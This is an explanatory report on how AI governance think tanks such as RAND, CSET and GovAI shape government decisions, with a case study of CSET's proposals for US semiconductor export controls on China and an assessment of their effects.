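# Think tanks in AI governance: how research at RAND, CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI reaches government decisions

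## What AI governance research organisations produce, and what makes some of the work technical

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and advises on it from outside government's decision-making bodies. Some now specialise in AI governance, the rules, institutions and procedures by which governments and companies decide how people may build and use artificial intelligence. They write for ministers, legislators, civil servants and the companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Three of the best known are RAND, a large American research corporation; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington; and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London.

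Demand for their work comes largely from shortages inside government, which GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, describes in the organisation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Officials often lack basic facts about what current AI systems can do and seldom have a full picture of their options, and their institutions have too few expert staff. Even plain factual questions were in dispute when he wrote, such as how much AI raises productivity and how American and Chinese AI companies compare. An outside organisation can try to measure what is in dispute, or work out a rule in enough detail for a ministry to use. It can also supply expert staff, through fellowships or by temporarily posting its own employees to a public body (a secondment).

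Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* reviews a long list of definitions of a think tank and finds no consensus. The main disagreement is about independence. American writers usually require a think tank to be independent of government, yet RAND, which everyone counts as one, has historically depended on government contracts. In Germany and the Netherlands, many think tanks have close ties to political parties. The chapter argues that government money need not distort research, and that the quality of the work depends on the culture and working relationships that develop around it. That seems right, but it gives a reader no way to tell from outside whether a particular study is sound.

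The political scientist Kent Weaver distinguished three types of think tank. "Universities without students" produce mainly book-length studies, contract researchers write shorter reports for the agency that pays them, and advocacy think tanks repackage existing research to push a position. Contract research often stays unpublished unless the agency chooses to release it, so anyone tracing a government decision back to research will see only part of what officials read.

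### Three organisations and who pays for them

RAND has been a nonprofit since 1948. It operates four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do research for the US government. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, one works for the Office of the Secretary of War, the Joint Staff and the defence agencies, and the other three support the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Homeland Security.

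RAND is also by far the largest of the three. *How We're Funded* puts its revenue for the 2025 fiscal year at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND initiates itself. The entries for federal agencies add up to about $334 million, or 71 per cent. Of that, $185 million came from national security agencies, the Air Force and the Army, which makes the defence establishment RAND's main client. Gifts and foundation grants made up another fifth of revenue. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* use a wider measure that includes investment returns and pledges, and report $555.7 million for the same year. They show that federal agencies supplied 92 per cent of RAND's contract and grant revenue in the United States.

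These sums cover all of RAND, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Two centres in its Global and Emerging Risks division concentrate on advanced AI. RAND created the broader of the two, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), in November 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. CAST studies the security of AI systems, the energy and computing power that AI needs, the overlap of AI with biology, and legal and policy options for governments. According to RAND's recruitment notice *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, the centre grew to about 75 full-time staff in less than three years. The other centre, described in RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that could match people at most intellectual work) would affect national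 security and relations between states.

RAND's AI centres depend less on government requests than a typical Pentagon contractor would. RAND says that, in general, requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. But it also says that much of CAST's research is independently initiated and supported by donors, and the AGI centre runs on operating income and gifts. Critics of philanthropic influence on AI policy have emphasised these arrangements. They also mean that CAST may have begun work on a report without any official waiting for it.

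In the Homeland Security Newswire interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev, who heads the division, compares its task to RAND's in its early years, when nuclear weapons were new and policymakers needed basic analysis before they could form a doctrine.

CSET opened in early 2019 as a policy research organisation within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In Brookings' terms it is a university-affiliated think tank, and unlike RAND it is not a separate corporation. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its purpose as giving decision-makers rigorous analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. Helen Toner, who helped to shape its research agenda from the start, has led it since September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Its money came mainly from one funder. Shortly before its third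 year, CSET announced a grant agreement that raised its total funding to more than $100 million over five years, or some $20 million a year on average. The announcement is more than five years old, so it is a poor guide to what CSET spends today.

GovAI is the smallest of the three. It began in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games and the idea that AI would transform the world was, in Garfinkel's word, speculative. It was an Oxford group for years, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. It moved its UK office to London that April. GovAI ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. Expenses almost doubled to $11.9 million, with roughly 60 per cent spent on people. Unlike RAND, GovAI has no main client and gets its income from donors, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),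 the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

RAND's revenue is about forty times GovAI's spending, but the groups that work on AI are much closer in size, with some 75 people at RAND's CAST and 40 at GovAI. The organisations also share people and funders. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* records that Toner sits on GovAI's board and was once a research affiliate there. GovAI lists Coefficient Giving and Longview as funders, and RAND names both among the philanthropic supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division. When one of these organisations endorses another's idea, that is some evidence for the idea, but weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

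### From published reports to closed meetings

AI governance research organisations typically produce reports on questions that officials might have to decide. For example, *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* (2025), by GovAI's Amelia Michael, examines American cloud companies' interest in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. It models a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre and compares the cost of building and running it in the UAE and the United States. The totals were about the same. The United States had cheaper energy, a more favourable natural environment and an established industry, while the UAE had lower building costs and fewer permit delays. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE and public data were sparse. If they are roughly right, lower costs do not explain the companies' interest,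 and officials have to consider other explanations, such as subsidies, business opportunities or a wish to hedge against delays in the United States.

These organisations come closest to ordinary academic work when they publish papers with original data. GovAI's Sam Manning and co-authors estimated that large language models could directly affect 17 per cent of the workforce's tasks at the average US company, and 47 per cent if firms partly built the models into the software their workers use. Manning also took part in a randomised controlled trial of AI tools in legal work, which found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks tested. GovAI lists its publications, reports and working papers together, and the list does not show which were peer reviewed.

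Datasets tend to stay useful longer than reports because other people can use them to answer new questions. GovAI's researchers contributed to AI SHARE, a database of surveys of public attitudes to AI from more than 200 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. CSET has a standing initiative that produces datasets, the Emerging Technology Observatory, and also publishes English translations of Chinese documents on technology policy. Even without added analysis, a translation can give officials who don't read Chinese evidence they could not otherwise use.

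Guides and proposed standards are closer to becoming rules. STREAM, by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for what an AI developer should disclose when it reports tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. A company can adopt such a document voluntarily, and a regulator can borrow from it.

Researchers also advise governments directly. Toner testified before the US Senate Committee on the Judiciary on 22 April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. GovAI staff answered requests, sent through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for expert opinion on the scope of the EU's AI Act. Testimony is public and dated, while replies to official requests are only sometimes public.

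RAND also runs games, a method with a long history in military planning. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for US security and a step towards a world transformed by AI. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants work through what the situation implies and how the government might respond. RAND says it has run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Each game produces an after-action report, but its effect on the participants is probably more important, though hard to measure.

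Private briefings leave the least public evidence. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group brought together 10 to 15 experts to discuss Britain's place in international AI policy under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Sella Nevo, CAST's director, says in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that his centre has given both the US government and frontier AI companies recommendations for data centres able to withstand attack by the most capable states. Outsiders can learn that such advice exists, but it is harder for them to find out what happened to it.

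### Technical AI governance

Some of this work needs lawyers and economists, and some needs engineers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) named and mapped the engineers' share, which it defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall, who completed his part at GovAI, led the large group of researchers who wrote it. The paper uses "technical" for work that draws on the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. Policy analysis compares policy options by their legal basis, costs, incentives and likely effects. Both belong to AI governance, and they differ more in method than in aim.

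Watermarking shows why the authors thought a separate field worthwhile. A watermark is a signal that marks a picture or text as AI-generated. People cannot perceive it, but a matching detector can find it. Lawmakers in several places took up the idea, but it was still unclear whether current watermarks do what lawmakers want and whether they will keep working as AI improves. A law requiring watermarks will achieve little if users can remove them.

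Reuel and colleagues identify three functions of technical work. First, it can identify where governments need to act. Someone who follows advances in video generation, for example, can predict the risk of convincing fakes earlier and more accurately than someone who waits for the first scandal. Second, it can inform a choice between options. A regulator may have to choose between a duty to register a model and a duty to disclose facts about it, or between checks before release and penalties afterwards, and the better choice can depend on technical detail. Third, it can enhance the options by making a new one possible. Outside auditors often have only "black-box" access to a model, meaning they can put in questions and read the answers but cannot look inside. Better methods for testing under those conditions would make thorough outside audits feasible where today they may not be.

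The paper groups open problems by what governance can act on (targets) and the abilities it needs (capacities). The targets are data, compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), models and algorithms, and deployment (the stage at which people use the finished system). Four of the six capacities apply to each target separately, and the table gives one open problem for each combination of these capacities and targets.

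| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment: evaluating systems and their effects | Finding problematic data in large datasets | Classifying what a computing job is for | Reliable tests of what a model can do | Measuring effects on society after release |
| Access: letting outsiders examine or use systems | Access to datasets that protects privacy | Providing computing power to those who lack it | Access to models for third parties | Access to logs of how people use a system |
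| Verification: checking claims about systems | Confirming what data a developer trained on | Confirming where a chip is | Confirming that a model has stated properties | Audits whose results others can check |
| Security: preventing theft, tampering and misuse | Preventing extraction of training data | Hardware that resists tampering | Preventing theft of a model | Detecting attempts to make a model misbehave |

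The remaining capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalisation means translating principles and legal requirements into concrete procedures and standards. Ecosystem monitoring means studying the field as a whole, including its supply chains, environmental costs and likely direction.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" offers its scheme to help researchers find useful problems. It does not claim that the capacities it lists are exhaustive or cleanly separate. Many of the tools are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether all of them can be built. Some of the aims conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to keep the model secure. Some tools could also be misused. For example, hardware that lets a regulator see who is training the largest models could let a government watch people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. The paper also warns against "techno-solutionism",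 which means treating a dispute over values as an engineering fault, and says that solving every problem it lists would not solve AI governance.

They also distinguish technical governance from AI safety research, though they accept that the two overlap. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work because it improves the system itself, while designing a test that lets a regulator check whether the model refuses is technical governance. The same engineer may do both, but the distinction is helpful because the regulator's test has to persuade people who do not trust the developer.

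### Who answers for an AI agent

AI agents are an example of how the two kinds of work fit together. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little supervision, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Suppose a user tells an agent to use stolen card details to order goods from an online shop, and the shop ships the goods and loses the money.

A policy analyst starts by asking who should be liable. If only the user is liable, the company that sells the agent has little reason to build in checks, and many users could not pay the damages. A liable seller would have that reason, but might refuse useful tasks or raise prices for everyone. If the shop bears the loss, it may shut out all agents, including those not involved in fraud. The analyst compares these results, looks at how existing fraud law treats similar cases, and recommends a rule, none of which requires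 programming.

However, a rule that makes the user pay works only if the shop can find the user, and the shop received only a series of web requests from a piece of software. Alan Chan, Kevin Wei, Sihao Huang and colleagues address this problem in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which GovAI includes in its highlighted research for the year. They point out that alignment techniques, which shape how an agent behaves, do not assure the other party to a transaction that a human will answer for an illegal order. They propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols that are external to the agents and govern how they interact with the rest of the world. They compare it to HTTPS, the protocol that protects connections between browsers and websites, which no single website could have provided for itself.

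The paper gives agent infrastructure three functions: attributing actions and other information to particular agents, users or other actors; shaping how agents interact; and helping people detect and remedy harmful actions. For attribution, the paper suggests building on systems that already confirm who a user is, such as OpenID, a standard that lets one website rely on another company's check of a person's identity.

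Under such a protocol, the user might prove her identity once to a provider, which would issue a digital credential to her agent. The agent would present this credential when placing an order, and the shop would check with the provider that the credential is valid, without necessarily learning her name. If the order proved fraudulent, the shop would report the credential, and the provider could identify the user to a court or the police. Engineers would have to work out whether a thief could copy the credential, how quickly a provider could cancel one, and what happens when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent.

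Somebody must then settle policy questions, such as whether shops may refuse agents that carry no credential, who may act as a provider, what evidence a court needs before it can order a name disclosed, and whether people should be able to send out an agent anonymously for lawful purposes. Chan went on to write about several of these questions, including the role governments should play in providing agent infrastructure, and whether Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which concerns telling people when they are dealing with AI, may require labels on what agents do. A liability rule would be hard to enforce without such a protocol, and shops and agent companies would have much less reason to adopt the protocol if no rule rewarded them for it.

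Most projects in the field combine technical and non-technical work, in varying proportions. CAST's work on compute aims to quantify how much computing power frontier AI needs, which is a technical task, and to find out how governments can use compute as a policy instrument, which is not. Michael's comparison of data centres is mostly economics, but it depended on engineering facts about power and cooling. Drafting STREAM required knowledge of what makes a laboratory test informative and of what a company could reasonably publish. Some work is almost entirely of one kind, such as surveys of public opinion, which need no engineering, or the design of tamper-resistant chips, which can proceed for a long time without legal advice.

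### The policy window

A good report may have no effect for years and then a large effect within a month. Political scientists explain this with the idea of a policy window, a period in which a government is ready to act on a problem and adopts ideas that are already worked out. John Kingdon set out the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government. He described three largely separate streams. In the first, officials come to see certain conditions as problems. In the second, specialists draft and refine proposals, often without a particular problem in mind. The third is politics, which changes with elections, appointments and public mood. A window opens when the three streams come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

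Think tanks mainly develop policy proposals. They have time to prepare a measure before anyone in office wants it, which busy ministries seldom do. Brookings notes that they also float trial proposals and bring together experts from inside and outside government to build agreement on them. GovAI, for example, began working on the governance of advanced AI when hardly any government had a policy on it.

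Research sometimes comes after a government has decided to act, when it can affect only how the decision is carried out. The US government's AI Action Plan gave the Department of Labor a mandate to measure how AI affects work, and Manning then wrote about how the department could do so. In 2026 GovAI expected much of its research on risk management to deal with how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. Such research can still matter a great deal, but saying that it affected how a law was carried out is a smaller claim than saying that it caused the law, and fund-raising literature does not always distinguish between the two.

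The policy window also makes influence harder to prove. If a government adopts a proposal soon after a scandal or a change of president, that event explains why it acted. The think tank can claim credit at most for the content of the measure, and several organisations may have had similar proposals ready.

### Four tests of influence

Claims of influence are easy to make. Nevo says that CAST has been "pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy", and GovAI reports a growing number of requests for its advice from companies and governments. Neither statement names a decision that would have gone differently. Four tests help to sort the stronger claims from the weaker ones:

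1. The decision repeats a specific number or wording from the research.
2. People who took part, or documents from the process, attest that officials used the research.
3. An author of the research held office, or had a formal part in the drafting, when the government decided.
4. No rival explanation fits the facts as well.

Wording from a research paper that reappears in a government text is the best evidence of influence that an outsider can check alone, provided the research came before the first official draft, not just the final text. An odd phrase or unusual figure is stronger evidence than a round number, which two groups can easily choose independently. Even a close match may only mean that both texts drew on the same earlier source.

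The strength of a claim that research influenced a government decision depends partly on who makes it. Think tanks report to donors and have good reason to believe in their own influence, so a director's account of the centre's importance is weak evidence on its own. An official's account is stronger, because officials gain little by crediting an outside paper. A citation in an official document is better still, because the official wrote it before anyone disputed the credit. However, governments sometimes cite research to support decisions they had already made.

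A researcher's official role shows that their ideas had a route into policy. GovAI's Markus Anderljung served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and GovAI has seconded staff to the UK's technology department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. People in such posts can put a proposal directly into a draft, but they also answer to superiors, bargain with colleagues and change their minds. A government may also appoint someone because it already shares their views, in which case the appointment reflects the policy rather than causing it.

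Ruling out rival explanations takes the most work, and it is the test people most often skip. It involves checking who else had proposed the same measure, whether companies were already doing it, what the officials' own staff had written, and whether some event would have forced the decision anyway. The case for influence is strong if it passes this test and the decision also repeats specific wording from the research. Evidence only that someone held a government office shows little more than that they had an opportunity to influence the decision.

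All four tests work better for public routes than for private ones. An agency may never share the contract research it paid for, and a meeting under the Chatham House Rule produces no attributable record. Influence that stops something is even harder to see, because if a briefing persuades an official to drop a clause from a draft, there is no wording left to compare.

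## CSET's research on chip supply chains and the US export controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Since December 2019, CSET had been publishing proposals for such export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technology to named countries or buyers). Saif Khan, who wrote or co-wrote the main proposals, later worked on semiconductor policy in the White House.

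### Why chips can be controlled at all

Engineers design advanced chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory, called a fab, builds the chips on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and tests and seals the chips. The chain has more than 1,000 steps spread over many countries, but some steps have very few suppliers. When Khan (2021) mapped the chain in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, American firms had 96 per cent of the EDA market. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States ran state-of-the-art fabs, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies sold about 65 per cent of all chipmaking equipment. Khan used "chokepoint" for anything that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies can supply.

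The narrowest chokepoint is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. Hacker explains the process in *How ASML took over the world*. A fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist) and shines light onto it through a pattern (a photomask). The fab then washes away the softened areas, etches the pattern into the silicon underneath and later fills the grooves with metal, repeating these steps for layer after layer.

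Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer detail. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines, and it makes nearly all immersion DUV machines, with Japan's Nikon a distant second.

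Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length in nanometres. The figure is only a label, but each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. Fabs need EUV to mass-produce 5-nanometre chips. They can reach 7 nanometres with immersion DUV by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Most of the later argument about export controls concerns this workaround.

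### What CSET proposed

Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's ability to make leading-edge chips. Four months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) drew the policy conclusion in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. China was investing tens of billions of dollars in fabs, but Khan and Flynn argued that it would have almost no chance of building advanced ones, or of keeping existing ones running, for years to come if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling it equipment.

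Khan's January 2021 brief turned this into a plan, with a decision tree for officials. Its main goal was to keep China from building advanced fabs by denying it EUV and immersion DUV machines, photomasks, photoresists and the help of EDA companies. If that proved politically impossible, the fallback was to slow China's chip designers. Once China depended on imported chips, the allies could refuse them to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and buyers who used them to violate human rights, while still selling to ordinary Chinese companies.

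Khan had an economic reason for refusing China chipmaking tools while still selling it chips. World demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are. If China can't build a fab, a company elsewhere will build it and buy much the same machines, so toolmakers lose revenue only for a while. A chip designer that loses its Chinese customers can't replace them this way. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year that Beijing spent on subsidising its own industry. The argument is weakest in assuming that China will import the chips it can't make. If China learns to build the tools instead, the toolmakers will permanently lose the Chinese market and face a subsidised competitor.

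The brief also estimated that a control covering the 45-nanometre node and everything more advanced would put $9.6 billion of projected Chinese equipment purchases in 2021 at risk. The figure fell to $7.5 billion for a threshold of 28 nanometres, $1.1 billion for 16 and zero for 5, because China had no 5-nanometre fabs. Khan thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometres would be effective for longer than one of 45, where Chinese fabs already had plenty of capacity.

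### Where the rules matched and where they did not

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the October 2022 rules. Its stated aim, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*, was to restrict China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications". BIS issued a second major round in October 2023 and a third in December 2024, which added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

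| Khan's recommendation (January 2021) | What governments did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China EUV machines | The Dutch government had let a licence lapse in 2019 and has allowed no sales since | Yes, but the policy came before the brief |
| Deny China immersion DUV machines | Dutch licensing began in 2023 for newer models and in 2024 for older ones, with many approvals | Partial |
| Set the threshold at 28 or 16 nanometres | BIS chose 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips | Yes |
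| Presume denial for Chinese fabs and exempt allied-owned ones | BIS presumed denial for Chinese-owned fabs and reviewed foreign-owned ones case by case | Close |
| Control photomasks, photoresists and EDA for advanced fabs | BIS covered American items for those fabs, but not Japanese photoresists | Partial |
| Act together with other producing countries | The US acted alone in 2022; Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 | Late |
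| Control technical data, to stop foreign firms repairing Chinese tools | BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence | Same aim, stronger method |
| Permit chip sales for civilian use | BIS required licences for powerful AI chips whoever the Chinese buyer was | No |
| Vet large purchases of cloud computing | The 2022 rules had no such duty; Commerce proposed identity checks in 2024 | No |

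The BIS controls match CSET's recommendations most closely on fab equipment. On finished chips, BIS was much stricter than CSET had advised, requiring a licence for the same Nvidia processor whether the buyer was a Chinese retailer or a Chinese weapons laboratory. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell under the licensing limit, and BIS then revised the limit.

The allies were more lenient on immersion DUV than Khan had advised. Ball (2025) pointed out in testimony to Congress that Dutch rules still let certain Chinese firms buy ASML's NXT:1980i to make older types of chip, although the machine can also make 7-nanometre ones. China therefore lost access to the best foreign chips but kept much of the equipment for printing its own, which was nearly the reverse of what CSET had recommended.

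### Khan's route into government

Khan earned physics degrees and spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer before he joined CSET, according to CSET's page *Saif Khan*. The Institute for Progress' page *Saif Khan* lists his later posts: Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president; Counselor and principal adviser on AI to the Secretary of Commerce; and senior adviser to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He has since left government to run a new think tank.

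In October 2026 Khan told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, that he and his colleagues at CSET had time to work on topics "before anybody really cared about AI policy", and so had "policy ideas on the shelf for when the policy window opened". At the NSC, he said, daily emergencies could easily take up the whole job, and an official who hadn't worked out the details of an agenda beforehand would lack the material to advance it. Officials could ask outside experts for ideas, but they needed expertise of their own to judge the answers, because companies with different interests gave conflicting advice on highly technical questions.

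The account is plausible and explains why detail mattered more than the general idea of restricting chips. But it comes from someone who is recruiting for a think tank and has good reason to value time spent in one.

A 16-nanometre threshold, a presumption of denial and separate treatment of allied-owned fabs appear in both CSET's brief and the 2022 rules. These matches are the best evidence of CSET's influence on the rules, but none is very distinctive. Chipmakers changed to a new type of transistor at around 16 nanometres, so officials could have chosen that threshold without reading CSET's brief.

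Testimony from participants is weaker. Schneider calls Khan perhaps his favourite example of someone whose writing became policy, but Schneider is an admirer who watched from outside, and Khan is describing his own career. Testimony from an official who had disagreed with Khan, or a drafting memo that cited the brief, would be much stronger evidence.

Khan says he spent a couple of years at the NSC, and Schneider remembers talking to him at Commerce in 2023. Khan was therefore probably at the NSC when officials were drafting the rules, which would have given his ideas a direct route into the decision.

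Other explanations considerably weaken the case that CSET's research led to the export controls. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defence, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to deny China EUV tools, so Washington was already using lithography as leverage when CSET's first paper came out. In 2020 the administration also cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American equipment. The congressionally created National Security Commission on AI recommended denying China EUV and immersion DUV tools in March 2021, but CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was a member, so the recommendation may not have been independent of CSET. CSET probably affected the design of the equipment controls, but the evidence that the United States would not have imposed controls without it is weak.

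### What the controls have done

China has kept producing better chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, much sooner than US policymakers had expected (The Republic of Agora, 2025). In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) forecast that in 2026 Chinese DUV machines would print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips), which Huawei would package into AI processors.

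Even so, the United States has far more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria gives a median estimate in October 2026 of about one million H100 equivalents for China's own chips and more than 30 million for the United States. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Chinese companies could reach almost another million by renting computing power in data centres in South-East Asia, a gap that Khan's proposal on cloud computing was meant to close. Zakaria warns that everyone's estimates are uncertain.

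The lead in models is harder to interpret. Khan told ChinaTalk that people commonly put the American lead at something like eight months, but that nobody understands well why it is that size. American companies may be ahead because they train larger models, and Chinese companies may be narrowing the gap through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An eight-month lead alongside a computing advantage of fifteen to one or more suggests that chip restrictions have a much less than proportional effect on model quality. They may have more effect on how many people and companies can use the models.

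Stockpiles and evasion also make it harder to judge whether the controls work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the trading firm that later founded the AI company DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the US controlled their export. DeepSeek's early success is therefore poor evidence that the controls failed. Smugglers have moved other chips into China, and checking the location of exported chips might catch some of this smuggling. On chipmaking equipment, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies disguise their identities to keep buying American technology. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce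 Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American firms are losing market share in China, and with it the revenue they need for research. ASML's sales there rose before they fell. China made up 15 per cent of ASML's revenue in Khan's 2021 figures, then 41 per cent of its system sales in 2024, 33 per cent in 2025 and 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. ASML attributed part of the 2024 peak to a backlog of old orders. Chinese fabs also seem to have bought early because they expected tighter rules, so the threat of controls may have led them to stockpile equipment that the controls were meant to keep from them.

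The most serious objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, supports limits on the most advanced chips but concedes that they have led Beijing to invest more in chipmaking. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) cites a Reuters report from December 2022, two months after the rules, that China was preparing about $150 billion in new subsidies and tax credits. Critics of the controls argue that if Chinese companies keep buying Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for them, and fewer will invest in making Huawei's chips usable. CNAS (2025) accepts that this argument has some merit.

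The usual reply is that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before the controls. The same Hoover chapter cites a 2017 estimate of $160 billion in earmarked subsidies, about as much as the later package, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* notes that China had prioritized making its own lithography machines before any American controls existed. Even so, Fang (2025), in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*, reports a CSET finding that China made little progress in lithography over five years. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes a state-backed effort that should deliver about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025 alone. Both sides are probably partly right. Beijing wanted independence anyway, but the controls made its chipmakers much more willing to buy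 inferior Chinese tools, which gives Chinese toolmakers the customers they need in order to improve.

### When raising the cost of access backfires

The self-sufficiency argument is about how buyers respond when a supplier that Washington can supervise becomes more expensive or harder to use. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), from RAND's AGI centre, addresses that question in general form. Most analysis of export restrictions and licensing has looked at supply, but this paper models demand. In the model, organisations and individuals choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it can't, based on their relative cost. Policy works by changing those costs, and the model identifies when this steers users as intended, does little or makes uncontrolled proliferation worse.

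The effect of a control depends on how good and how cheap the alternative is. Suppose a company can rent monitored chips for $100 a day or do the same work on unmonitored chips for $130. If new checks add $20 to the price of the monitored chips, the company stays and the regulator learns more about it. If they add $40, the company leaves and the regulator can no longer see what it is doing, unless a subsidy for the monitored chips or a crackdown that raises the price of the others keeps it there. The quality and price of the alternatives differ a great deal between finished chips and lithography machines.

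### The 2026 report on DUV machines

Khan's new organisation, the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), argues that China will have no adequate alternative for lithography for years. Khan and Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, wrote its first major report, published on 26 September 2026. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion DUV machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to a Chinese-language article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. About 270 were NXT:1980i models, including some 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China and includes any machines that have since gone out of use.

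Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i machine could support production of more than 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C equivalents a year, if the fab had enough of all the other equipment. At that rate, 270 machines could support more than 27 million a year, many times what China makes. Actual output is lower partly because many of the machines make other kinds of chip, and partly because etching and deposition tools (which carve and add layers of material) are in short supply.

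The projections assume that China will solve those other shortages. Brown told ChinaTalk that he and Khan then asked how many AI chips China could make if lithography machines were the only limit. If imports stopped now, and China moved every machine to its most advanced fabs and made only AI chips, its output would still be at most around a tenth of American output through 2035. ChinaTalk's summary of the report mentions a gap of about a hundred to one by the mid-2030s. In a scenario that Brown does not present as a forecast, China could come near parity within ten years if imports continued at the rate of 2024 and 2025, American growth tapered off and Beijing gave priority to AI.

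The whole argument also depends on the assumption that China cannot make enough good immersion machines until some time in the 2030s. Twenty machines in 2027 would be far too few to disprove this, but if production doubled each year after that, it would pass 90 a year by 2030. The machines would also have to be good enough to make AI chips, and Chinese fabs have little experience with domestic machines.

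In *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware considers the import total plausible but finds that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts. The yearly figures imply that China took 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68 per cent in 2025. He adds that it is unclear how many of the advanced machines are running.

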